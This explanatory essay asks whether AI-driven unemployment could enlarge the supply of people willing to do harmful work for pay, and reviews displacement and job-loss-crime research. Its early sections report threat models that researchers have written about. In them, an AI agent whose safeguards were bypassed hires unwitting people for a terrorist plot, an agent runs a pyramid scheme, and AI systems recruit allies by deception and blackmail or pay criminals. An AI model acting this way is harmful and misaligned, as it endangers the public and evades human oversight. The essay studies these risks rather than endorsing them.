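# Mass unemployment and the supply of people willing to do harmful work for pay

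## What is the argument, and who has made it?

People usually worry about mass unemployment for economic reasons, but it may also threaten security. If automation puts many people out of work, some will need money badly enough to do harmful things for pay, and criminals, hostile governments or artificial intelligence (AI) systems could hire them. The argument spans labour economics, criminology and AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

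Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who gets round the safeguards of an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or payments, to reach a goal) and sets it to work on a terrorist attack. The agent has no body, so it splits the plan into errands and hires people to run them. One buys fertiliser and another buys a backpack. Others rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place, and buy tickets to it. Every errand is legal, and someone who runs only one of them would not know about the plan. Krook focuses on who would be criminally liable and does not discuss unemployment. But if the same five postings appeared in a city where a fifth of the adults had lost their jobs, more people would presumably answer them, for less money, and a few might carry on even after working out what they were part of.

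### The steps

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Automation displaces many workers. A displaced worker is a person who loses a job because of a layoff, a closure or automation, and not through personal fault.
2. Need lowers their reservation prices. A reservation price is the lowest pay at which a given person would accept a given task.
3. People differ in what their morals allow, so a larger pool of people short of money holds more who will accept a harmful task. The people who would do a given task at a given price are the willing pool.
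4. Buyers exist whose plans lack human hands. A buyer is whoever wants a harmful task done and pays for it.
5. Buyer and worker can find each other without the police catching them.
6. Public support for people without work, together with policing, does not cancel the effect.

Some steps in the argument are factual, and others are forecasts. Economists can measure how much work automation has displaced so far, and whether people who lose their jobs commit more crimes afterwards. Psychologists can test how much people differ in the harm they will do for money. Court records show whether buyers exist and whom they hire. The forecasts are that displacement will become massive and lasting, that hiring for harm will remain hard to detect once police and online platforms have adapted to it, and that governments will not pay displaced workers enough to keep them out of the market for harmful work.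 Even the factual steps involve some extrapolation, because what laid-off workers do when there are other jobs to look for may be a poor guide to what they would do when there are hardly any.

The step about the larger pool is easy to get wrong. Displacement adds nobody to the population. It moves people from the group with work to the group without, and the willing pool grows only if people in the second group are readier to say yes. Relative willingness, or r, measures this: it is how many times as likely a person without work is to accept a harmful task as a similar person with work. If N is the number of adults, u the share of them without work, and p the share of people with work who would accept, then

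willing pool = N × p × (1 + u(r − 1)).

In a hypothetical city of a million adults, 1% of those with work would do a certain harmful task for a certain sum, and r is 3, so 3% of those without work would. If the share of adults out of work quadrupled from 5% to 20%, the number of willing people would grow by 27%, from 11,000 to 14,000. For that number to double, r would have to be 11. If r were 1, it would stay at 10,000 regardless of how many people were out of work.

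So a good deal depends on how large r is and whether the buyer was short of people to begin with. Someone who needs five errands done in a city with 11,000 possible takers has trouble finding the right five and trusting them, and 3,000 more candidates may not help much. The binding constraint is the one missing ingredient that keeps a harmful plan from going ahead. Mass unemployment could matter a lot if that constraint is the number of willing workers or what they charge, but a bigger pool changes very little if it is expertise, a weapon, or a safe way of making contact.

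### Who would be buying, and who would be working

Criminals are the most familiar buyers of harmful work. In 2015 Europol, the European Union's police agency, predicted that hierarchical gangs would give way to individual criminal entrepreneurs who come together for a project and sell their skills as a service. According to the extract in Statewatch's *Exploring tomorrow's organised crime*, Europol already saw this in cybercrime and expected it to spread to drug trafficking, people smuggling and counterfeiting. A criminal trade organised by project has more openings for outsiders than one based on family and long loyalty. But Europol was describing people with knowledge and experience, and a bookkeeper or van driver who has lost their job may not have the kind that criminals want.

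States buy too. Intelligence services already pay disposable agents, untrained civilians who carry out sabotage or similar acts for money.

The buyer could also be an AI system acting on its own. This differs from an AI system that hires people for a criminal, where the criminal is still the buyer and the software is a broker. In Krook's example of an AI acting on its own, a user who does not want a crime committed tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through the freelance site Fiverr to establish the company and organise its meetings.

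An AI system has the clearest need for human hands, because it has none, but that need may not last, since the technology that displaces workers can also displace accomplices. Europol's Innovation Lab said in a study published on 8 December 2025 that organised crime began using unmanned systems in 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*. The Lab expects police to be dealing with drones as "tools in theft" by 2035, according to Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*. Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, raises a worry that is nearly the opposite of the unemployment argument, that people in power will get cheap "AI employees" that never push back against an unethical request. If he is right, a buyer with enough software has less need for willing people, and human reluctance is no longer much of a safeguard, whether or not people have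 jobs.

Some workers know they are helping to cause harm, and others do not. An unwitting worker is hired for a step that looks harmless and does not know its purpose. English law has an old category for such people, the innocent agent. Krook illustrates it with the case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the murder, and his wife went free because she did not know about the poison.

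Krook points out that some people will suspect a crime and take care not to ask, and that a court may count this wilful ignorance as a guilty mind. Unemployment could well make it more common, since a person who badly needs the fee has a reason not to ask what the job is for.

Krook also made the case in a shorter post on the forum LessWrong, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*. One reader questioned how much harm a buyer could do with unwitting workers alone. Human criminals could hire unwitting helpers in the same way, the reader wrote, and sometimes do, yet "it's not a huge problem". The reader also doubted that anyone could get much crime done through freelance sites without at least some of the hired people knowing.

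That objection weakens Krook's scenario more than it weakens the argument about unemployment. A person who thinks the job is innocent does not need a low reservation price for crime, or weak morals, to take it. For a buyer who can hide the job's purpose, unemployment adds to the number of people looking for odd jobs but does little else, so the better an AI system is at disguising a plan, the less the argument depends on mass unemployment. A buyer who cannot hide the purpose needs people who will knowingly do the work, and then people's need for money and their moral differences start to matter.

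### Who holds which part

There seems to be no standard statement of the whole argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly writing about something else.

The most developed part of the argument is the idea that an AI system could get people to act for it. Holden Karnofsky set this out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asked how software without a body could threaten anyone, and answered in part that AI systems could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would receive valuable inventions and instructions for making money. In return they would rent servers and buy property, which on paper would belong to a human, making it hard for the authorities to detect the danger and respond. Other people, "unwitting, or allied", might help to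 build robots with hidden back doors. Pay plays some part in this account, but it doesn't depend on the allies needing money. The essay mentions mass unemployment as a separate and lesser concern.

A year later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the point about payment more directly. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he argued that an AI with a good command of language but no robotics could still do great damage, because it could pay or influence people to act for it. He added that organised crime would probably carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying. These recruits are professional criminals, who were available before automation put anyone out of work. Bengio also wrote that a few people with violent or misguided intentions are enough for major harm, but he meant people who get hold of a dangerous technology, whereas the step about moral differences concerns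 people who sell their labour.

Later work examines how buyers and sellers of harmful work find each other and how the buyers pay. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) discusses smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay out automatically when certain conditions are met. A seller who is certain of payment has less reason to care who the buyer is, and that could attract hitmen, troll farms and bribable politicians, as well as honest suppliers who don't know the customer is an AI. In one scenario, an AI agent places bets on the deaths of politicians, and the automatic payout draws in people who want to collect, perhaps long after the agent has been shut down. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) starts from an old assumption in security planning, that attackers have to find accomplices slowly, through dark-web forums, encrypted messages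 or personal contacts. AI agents can now hire people through marketplaces, which removes much of that friction.

All of these writers explain how an AI system could recruit and pay people, but they mostly assume that willing people will be available. This assumption poses a problem for the argument about unemployment. If an AI system could find all the help it needed when jobs were plentiful, mass unemployment would make an existing danger somewhat worse rather than create a new one.

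People who write about work and AI safety have mostly considered other harms. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, urged the field to put the future of work ahead of its usual concerns. The six risks they list include automation that outpaces society's ability to adapt, a decline in shared prosperity, and the erosion of creative labour markets, but not crime. Others treat falling labour participation as a danger in its own right, since a government in a depression would have less money and less capacity to deal with a dangerous AI system. That makes unemployment a security problem, but the argument doesn't involve unemployed people taking harmful jobs.

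Bengio comes closest to linking mass unemployment to the supply of people willing to do harmful work for pay in a different essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. To reduce the number of people who might use AI for mass killing, he proposed reforms against misery, poor education and injustice, because these can lead to anger and violence. He gave AI's disruption of the job market as a further reason for such reforms. But the people he describes act out of anger rather than for pay.

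### Hiring and unrest

A better-known claim, which also relies on anger as the motive, is that AI will cause mass unemployment and that mass unemployment will cause riots or revolution. Wilkins made a version of it in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, on the technology site Futurism, though he cautioned that the mass unemployment is still a major "if". He quoted the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who thinks that AI "generates the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence". Besides jobs, the grievances Veilleux-Lepage lists include data centres that companies force on small towns and constant surveillance by private security firms. He expects that as executives hire more guards, the violence will shift towards softer targets, such as researchers on open campuses, power substations and local politicians who approved a data centre.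 According to To Vima, Europol imagined a similar scenario in its 2025 study, in which "displaced workers" in poor urban areas with high unemployment stage protests and attack robots.

People can riot without anyone paying them, but they need a grievance that many others share and are willing to show in public. A paid arsonist may have no grievance and would much rather go unnoticed. Evidence about riots is therefore weak evidence about paid harm. A country could go through a long slump with no riots while its trade in paid harm grew, or it could have riots without any growth in that trade.

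The same person can have both political and financial motives. Someone who already hates a nearby data centre might burn it for less money than a stranger would ask, or for nothing. The act is political violence if that person would have done it anyway, and a hire if it took an offer of money.

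## How much work has automation displaced so far?

The argument starts from the claim that automation displaces many workers, but a machine can take over part of a job without putting anyone out of work. Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and new technology changes the demand for workers in three ways. The displacement effect is the direct loss of work when a machine does tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect increases demand for workers, because cheaper production lowers prices, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks the machine can't do. New technology also creates new tasks, such as checking a chatbot's answers.

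If an insurer with 100 claims clerks automates 30% of their work, it needs only 70 clerks to handle the same number of claims. But if lower prices bring in 50% more claims, it needs 105. Economists have to measure which of these happens and can't work it out from theory alone, because it depends on how far prices fall, how strongly customers respond and how quickly new tasks appear.

### Industrial robots

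The number of industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble, quadrupled in the United States and western Europe between 1993 and 2007. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates how this increase affected American workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into commuting zones, which are local labour markets, and scored each one by its exposure to robots. The score combines the growth of robots in each of 19 industries with that industry's share of local employment before the robots arrived, so a zone with a lot of carmaking scores high even if its own factories bought no robots. They used this score instead of counting each zone's robots because whatever leads a town's factories to buy robots may also affect its jobs. For the same reason, they took the growth figures from European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics,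 which leaves out purchases that only American conditions can explain.

Over the period the United States gained about one robot per thousand workers. In the average commuting zone this lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. That is a loss of about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and services that had depended on local wages. Other parts of the country gained from cheaper goods. After Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for this, the national losses were 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they also depend on a model of trade between zones.

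Two findings count against the obvious rival explanation, that something else, such as Chinese imports, hit the same factory towns at the same time. The industries that bought robots did not face especially strong import competition, and the zones exposed to robots had shown no unusual trend in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990. The result also held when Acemoglu and Restrepo left out carmaking.

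Robots did displace workers, but not on the scale that the security argument requires. In the hypothetical city of a million adults, a fall of 0.2 points puts 2,000 more people out of work. If people without work are three times as willing to do a harmful task (r = 3), that adds 40 people to a willing pool of 11,000. The factory towns that took most of the losses would have seen a larger change.

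### The job market in late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people, in November 2026, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The rate has stayed below 5% since September 2021.

A low unemployment rate can hide some displacement, because it counts as unemployed only people who are looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, pointed out that the rate fell in November because 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The economists Rainey quoted disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the country was at or near full employment and had few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union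 called the report "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" economy.

Slow job growth may have nothing to do with AI. In *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. To find an effect of AI, researchers have to compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

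### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and was updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle take on, and follows employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

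The study found no widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Employment in its sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

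This gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from firing more of them. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. That is some reason to suspect AI, since high interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously hit those occupations hardest.

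Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did 18 points worse than in the least exposed fifth. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused this gap, and their own checks give grounds for doubt. The gap halved to 9 points once they allowed for how many people in each occupation had been to college. Graduates may have been having a bad few years for other reasons. Or AI may be good at exactly what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

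Using public employment records, Meng and Chen found in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16% by the end of 2025, relative to other industries and to older workers. But they ran the same comparison on the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths, long before ChatGPT, and found declines of about 15% and 18%. This is probably because people who have yet to be hired suffer most when firms stop hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of this research, also raises that possibility.

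In the earlier slumps, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but recently their employment has held up. The United States also hasn't had a recession since ChatGPT came out, so a recession-sized gap still needs explaining. But the timing makes it hard to attribute the gap simply to AI. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, though ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Young people are probably finding it harder to get into these jobs, but it is much less clear how much of the difficulty is due to AI.

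### Studies that find little or no effect

A weakness of the payroll research is that exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. To address this, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about their use of AI. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. The study linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after chatbots arrived.

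Two years after ChatGPT came out, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects of chatbots larger than 2% on earnings or hours. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but firms that encouraged chatbot use were no more likely to have cut young staff than firms that didn't. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against AI being the cause of the decline.

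The study has two limits. Its records stop in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few firms could hand whole projects to it. It would also miss any loss that affected adopters and non-adopters alike, because it compares the two groups. For instance, a firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected to automate their work the next year would still count as a non-adopter.

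American studies of workers of all ages mostly agree with the Danish one. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the mix of occupations would shift away from the vulnerable ones. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they reported that the mix had stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than elsewhere, though Brookings notes that the survey they used is much smaller than the ADP sample and less informative about narrow age groups. A loss confined to people in their early twenties would barely show in figures for the whole workforce.

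### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Layoff announcements are more alarming. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts, 28% of the month's total, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first 11 months of the year, the total was 142,393, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Insurers and consumer goods makers have joined technology companies in citing AI.

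Employers give these reasons themselves, and nobody checks them. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. If AI were adding a large new wave of layoffs, total cuts ought to be rising, but they were 692,510 in the year to November, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Some announced cuts are years away or may never happen. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

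The count can also be too low. A firm that stops recruiting graduates has no cuts to announce, and the payroll data suggest that this is more common than cutting existing jobs. But even if all 142,393 announced cuts had taken place and nobody affected had found another job, they would account for about 2% of the people now unemployed.

### Who is losing work

Most of the people whom AI may have kept out of work so far are in their early twenties and can't get a first office job. They aren't displaced workers in the strict sense, because they never had the job. The number of people willing to do harmful work for pay depends on how many people lack work, regardless of how they came to lack it. But studies of people who were laid off are less informative about this group, and people with no work history often can't claim unemployment insurance.

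Robots mainly displaced people in routine manual work, such as assembly. AI exposure is higher in jobs that require a degree, but the evidence is mixed on whether graduates are affected more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among young workers in exposed jobs that don't require a degree, and Meng and Chen cite a comparison by Ozimek and Goldschlag in which employment weakened among young adults both with and without degrees. A jobless programmer and a jobless warehouse worker would be useful to different buyers. The programmer might be able to help with online fraud, while the warehouse worker is a more likely recruit for errands that must be done in person.

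A larger gap in the evidence is geographic, since the research comes mostly from the United States and a few countries in northern and western Europe. Meng and Chen report that in France, both hires and contract terminations have fallen among young people in highly exposed jobs, which resembles the American pattern. Findings from rich countries may not apply in places where call centres and outsourced office work are a main route into the middle class and people who don't get those jobs have less to fall back on.

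People can also become poorer without losing their jobs, which could lower their reservation prices too. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models how AI might do this. An employer who can't watch a worker has to pay enough to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose careful work takes 10 units of effort, careless work takes 3, and careless work fails half the time. The employer must then pay at least 14 for success, which is the difference in effort divided by the chance of failure. If AI cuts the effort to 9 and 1, both ways of working get easier, but the difference grows and the required pay rises to 16. Some employers will give up on careful work and offer a worse job at lower pay. This is only theory so far, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting the number of young people they employ rather than base pay.

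### Forecasts of larger losses

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast this with Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. If Acemoglu is right, AI's effect on the economy will be too small to cause mass unemployment. Amodei's five years run to 2030, so his forecast could still prove correct despite an unemployment rate of 4%.

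Economists who doubt the larger forecasts can point to a long record of failed ones. Keynes predicted "technological unemployment" in 1929, and Wassily Leontief later doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a more recent example, a prominent study that estimated about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of them had kept growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that forecasts that add up the jobs a machine could do often make the mistake of ignoring how the rest of the economy responds. Part of that response is the creation of new tasks, which 17% of chatbot users at Danish workplaces that promoted the tools had already taken on.

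The record of past automation offers limited reassurance about AI because earlier machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. Displaced workers could move to tasks the machines couldn't do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit the "generality of human capability" for the continued employment and higher wages that followed earlier waves of technology. An AI system that could learn the new tasks as quickly as people do would leave displaced workers without that option. Stable figures for pay and hours today wouldn't rule this out, since Humlum and Vestergaard argue that new technology reorganises work well before it affects either.

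The United States is currently far from mass unemployment. In a labour force of about 172 million, an unemployment rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work than in November 2026, and a rate of 20% would mean about 28 million more. At this year's pace, the cuts that employers blame on AI would take more than sixty years to total 10 million, even if nobody who lost a job found another. If the annual number kept growing by 160%, the total would pass 10 million in 2030. One year's growth is a poor basis for a forecast, but the gap between these two results shows that the present level of cuts is also a poor guide to the end of the decade.

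If r is 3, even unemployment of 10% would make the willing pool only about 11% larger than it is now.

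## Does losing a job make people more likely to commit crimes?

The value of 3 for r is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured r directly, since nobody records offers to do harm and who accepts them. The nearest substitute is research on ordinary crime. Economists in several countries have linked employment records to police or court records to check whether the same people offend more after losing a job. In Brazil, Norway and Denmark, they offended roughly 20% to 40% more. But so few of them offended beforehand that the extra offenders come to about half a percent of the people laid off, or less.

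### What a layoff changes

Most of this research builds on *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. The economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders want much the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. In his model, a person commits an offence if

q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y) > V.

Y is what the offence brings in, counting thrills and guilt as well as money. The probability of conviction is q (Becker calls it p), and f is the punishment converted into money. U is the person's utility function, which measures how much an amount of money is worth to them. V is the utility they could get from spending the time on something else, such as a lawful job. The left side is the average value of the offence, weighted by the chance of conviction.

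The model gets simpler for a person who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome. It also helps to separate guilt from the money. If w is what lawful work would pay for the same time, and m is the sum that would make up for the guilt, then

reservation price = w + q × f + m.

Suppose a harmful task takes a day that would otherwise bring in $120 in wages (w), the chance of conviction is 5%, the punishment (f) is equivalent to losing $6,000, and m is $50. The person would want at least $470 to do the task. A layoff reduces w to zero. It also reduces f, because Becker counts lost earnings as part of the cost of prison, and a person without a job has fewer earnings to lose. If f falls to $3,000, the reservation price falls to $200. For someone whose m is $50,000, the same layoff lowers the price only from $50,420 to $50,150, which would make little difference to most buyers.

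A layoff can also make the same amount of money matter more to a person. Economists call people liquidity-constrained if they have no savings and can't borrow, and $200 matters more to them when the rent is due. Unemployment benefits could reduce crime mainly by easing this need for cash. Benefits that people receive regardless of how they spend the day don't raise w, but they help pay the rent.

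*Job Displacement and Crime*, a study of Norwegian men by Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, considers two further effects of job loss that have less to do with replacing lost pay. People without jobs have more free time and more chances to get into trouble, and the strain of losing a job can wear down their self-control. Either effect could lead to fights or drunk driving, which bring in no money.

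### Mass layoffs in Brazil

People who lose their jobs differ from people who keep them, so simply comparing their crime rates would be misleading. Brazilian courts prosecute about 0.4% of continuously employed men in a given year, but up to 1% of men aged 18 to 20 who lose a job that year. Some of those young men may have lost the job because they were already in trouble.

To get around this, Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, looked at mass layoffs, in which a firm with at least 15 workers dismisses a third or more of them within a year. Firms usually do this because business is bad, not because of anything a particular worker did. They paired each man who lost his job this way with a man who kept his. The two were born in the same year, worked in the same state and broad industry, and had similar pay and length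 of service. Their firms were of similar size, but the second man's had no mass layoffs. The two groups' prosecution rates moved in parallel before the layoffs and diverged afterwards, which is good evidence that the layoffs caused the difference.

Before the layoffs, about 52 in every 10,000 of the men who would lose their jobs faced prosecution each year. Losing the job raised this to about 64, an increase of 23%, and the rate stayed near that level for the four years the study covers. Both numbers are too low, because the court data include the defendant's name in only about 8 million of 14.5 million criminal cases. Britto and colleagues calculate that adjusting for the missing names would nearly double both numbers but leave the 23% increase unchanged.

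Crimes with an economic motive rose by 43% and violent crimes by 17%. Robbery rose most, by 91%, and drug offences rose by more than half. But prosecutions for failing to obey an official also rose by 44%, and traffic offences by 12%. Disobeying an official earns no money, so Britto and colleagues suspect that psychological stress explains part of the increase.

Another possibility is that police pay more attention to men without jobs. To check this, Britto and colleagues looked only at cases in which police caught someone in the act, because officers then have less discretion about whom to pursue. These cases rose by 134%, far more than prosecutions in general, partly because they include many robberies and drug deals.

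Britto and colleagues estimate that job loss raised the chance of prosecution by 7% for the least affected tenth of workers and by 68% for the most affected tenth. Age and length of service explain most of this variation, and the effect was largest for young men and recent hires. Education, pay and the local murder rate made little difference.

That matters for AI because the people it may be keeping out of work are mostly in their early twenties. But many of them are graduates looking for a first office job, whereas the Brazilian men in the study had already held a job and had about ten years of schooling on average.

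Among sons (average age 22) who lived with a laid-off parent, the yearly prosecution rate rose by 18%, from 1.06% to about 1.25%. The sons' own employment did not change. Britto and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole household was short of money. They found no clear effect on laid-off workers' brothers or on the male partners of laid-off women.

### Denmark, Norway and Colombia

Studies from richer countries find similar results. In *Job Displacement and Crime*, Rege and colleagues followed about 361,000 Norwegian men aged 18 to 40, of whom 84,000 left a workplace during a mass layoff. Bennett and Ouazad (2016), in a Danish working paper of the same title, tracked men born between 1945 and 1960 who had worked for the same firm for at least three years.

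| Study | What counts as a crime | Yearly rate before layoff | Rate after layoff | Relative increase | Extra offenders per 10,000 men laid off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britto and colleagues (Brazil) | Prosecution | 0.52% | 0.64% | 23% | 12 a year |
| Rege and colleagues (Norway) | Police charge | 1.96% | 2.34% | about 20% | 38 in the first year |
| Bennett and Ouazad (Denmark) | Offence that led to a conviction | 1.33% | 1.85% | 39% | 52 in the first year |

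In the table, about 98% or more of laid-off men have no recorded offence in a given year, even after the offending rate rises by a fifth or two fifths. The base rates don't show that Norwegians commit more crime than Brazilians, because Norwegian police charges include misdemeanours such as drunk driving and shoplifting, and the Norwegian records have no missing names.

The studies differ on who is most affected and for how long. The Danish increase was the largest of the three, even though the men were in their thirties and forties and had been with their employers for years. The Brazilian pattern suggests that such men would react least, so it would be unwise to assume from the Brazilian results that only young workers are a concern. The Danish increase was also concentrated among men with no more than a high school education, while schooling made no difference in Brazil. In Norway the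 effect faded within about four years, but in Denmark it was still 0.46 percentage points after four years.

*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) examines layoffs in 2010 in Medellín, which then had one of the highest murder rates in the world. The probability of arrest in the data was only 0.19%, partly because the study counted only first arrests. Arrests of laid-off workers rose sharply in the year of the layoff and remained higher afterwards. Young relatives in the same household were also arrested more often. Relative to the employment lost, the response was stronger than in Denmark or Norway.

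### Money, time or stress

If people offend after a layoff because they need cash, unemployment benefits ought to prevent it. A rule in Brazil makes it possible to test this. Workers who have claimed benefits after one layoff can claim them again only if the next layoff comes at least 16 months later. Men laid off just before and just after this cutoff should differ only in whether they qualify.

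Men who just qualified for benefits received about 2.6 more monthly payments, each worth nearly 80% of their old wage, than men who just missed out. In the first six months, 0.37% of the men who just missed out faced prosecution, and the rate was 21% lower among those who just qualified. After adjusting for men who qualified but didn't draw benefits, Britto and colleagues estimate that the payments reduced crime by 37% among the men who received them because of the rule, enough to cancel the increase from losing a job.

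This result is less certain than the 23% rise. If benefits had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. The evidence is firmer for men under 30, whose prosecution rate was 30% lower if they qualified for benefits. There was no clear effect on older men.

The timing also points to a shortage of cash. Men who qualified for payments offended less only while the payments lasted, and arrests of men caught in the act rose by 36% immediately after the last one. Free time is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the men who qualified worked 39% fewer months in the first half-year and still offended less. They also cannot have been afraid of losing their benefits, because Brazil did not cancel benefits after an arrest.

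In Medellín, easier access to consumer credit weakened the link between layoffs and arrests, as one would expect if laid-off people were committing crimes because they were short of cash.

The Scandinavian evidence is more mixed. Bennett and Ouazad (2020), in *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime*, used changes in Danish benefit rules to separate the effects of lost wages and benefits on crime, and found that benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost wages. But crime spiked when people's eligibility for benefits ran out. It was also lower while people were on "active" benefits, which came with activities such as training, than while they were on passive ones.

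Norway had generous benefits too, typically about two thirds of previous earnings for up to three years, and unemployment as low as 2.5% in 2007. Crime among laid-off men still rose by about 20%. Rege and colleagues used the date of each offence to show that crimes other than property crimes increased more on working days than at weekends, which suggests that idle time matters for these offences. Property crime, where money is the more obvious motive, rose by about 60% from a much lower base.

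Perhaps benefits prevent more crime in Brazil because a Brazilian without them is much closer to going hungry. In Denmark and Norway, where nearly everyone has some support, any crime that still follows a layoff may be due more to boredom and distress. A person who offends for those reasons isn't necessarily more willing to do harm for pay.

### Robots and property crime

These studies compare people who lost jobs with people who didn't, whatever caused the layoffs. *Robots and Crime* (Liang, Sabia and Dave, 2025) looks at automation specifically, and compares places rather than people. It uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach, but with counties instead of commuting zones, and it measures arrests as well as jobs.

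A county's exposure score again depends on its earlier mix of industries. Robot adoption in nine European countries serves as the instrument, a variable that is correlated with American robot adoption but should be linked to American crime only through it.

Between 2004 and 2010, one more robot per thousand workers led to 4% to 5% more arrests for property crime. The increase came from burglary, theft and especially car theft. The estimates for violent crime were close to zero. A simpler comparison that covers 1993 to 2010 and uses the European figures directly gives an increase of only 1.2% in property-crime arrests. One robot per thousand workers is a large change, about what the whole country gained between 1993 and 2007. A 10% increase in exposure to robots meant 0.2% to 0.3% more property-crime arrests.

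Several checks support the result. Robots installed in the 2000s did not predict changes in arrests in the 1970s and 1980s, so arrests in the exposed counties were not already following a different trend. The effect also appeared outside carmaking. Crimes reported to the police showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the police had merely started arresting more people.

Liang and colleagues calculate that robots led to about one extra property-crime arrest for every 60 workers displaced. That figure is rough, since their main estimates for 1993 to 2010 are 0.059 more arrests and 11.3 fewer people in work per thousand adults, or about one arrest per 190 workers. They estimate that robots led to about 47,000 extra arrests nationally from 2004 to 2010, at a cost to society of $322 million.

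After 2010, the effects of robots on crime and employment both disappeared. This fits the idea that robots had affected crime by reducing employment. Research from China gives weaker support for this idea. Liang and colleagues cite one study that found less crime where robots had improved job prospects for people with little education, but also a working paper that used similar data and found more crime.

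### Crime in past slumps

If job loss leads to crime, crime should rise when unemployment does. Brazil roughly fits this pattern. Britto and colleagues note that between 1991 and 2017 the share of men with jobs fell from 78% to 66% while murders rose from 18.5 to 30 per 100,000 people, and that the murder rate closely followed downturns in the job market. The United States has had at least three episodes that don't fit the pattern.

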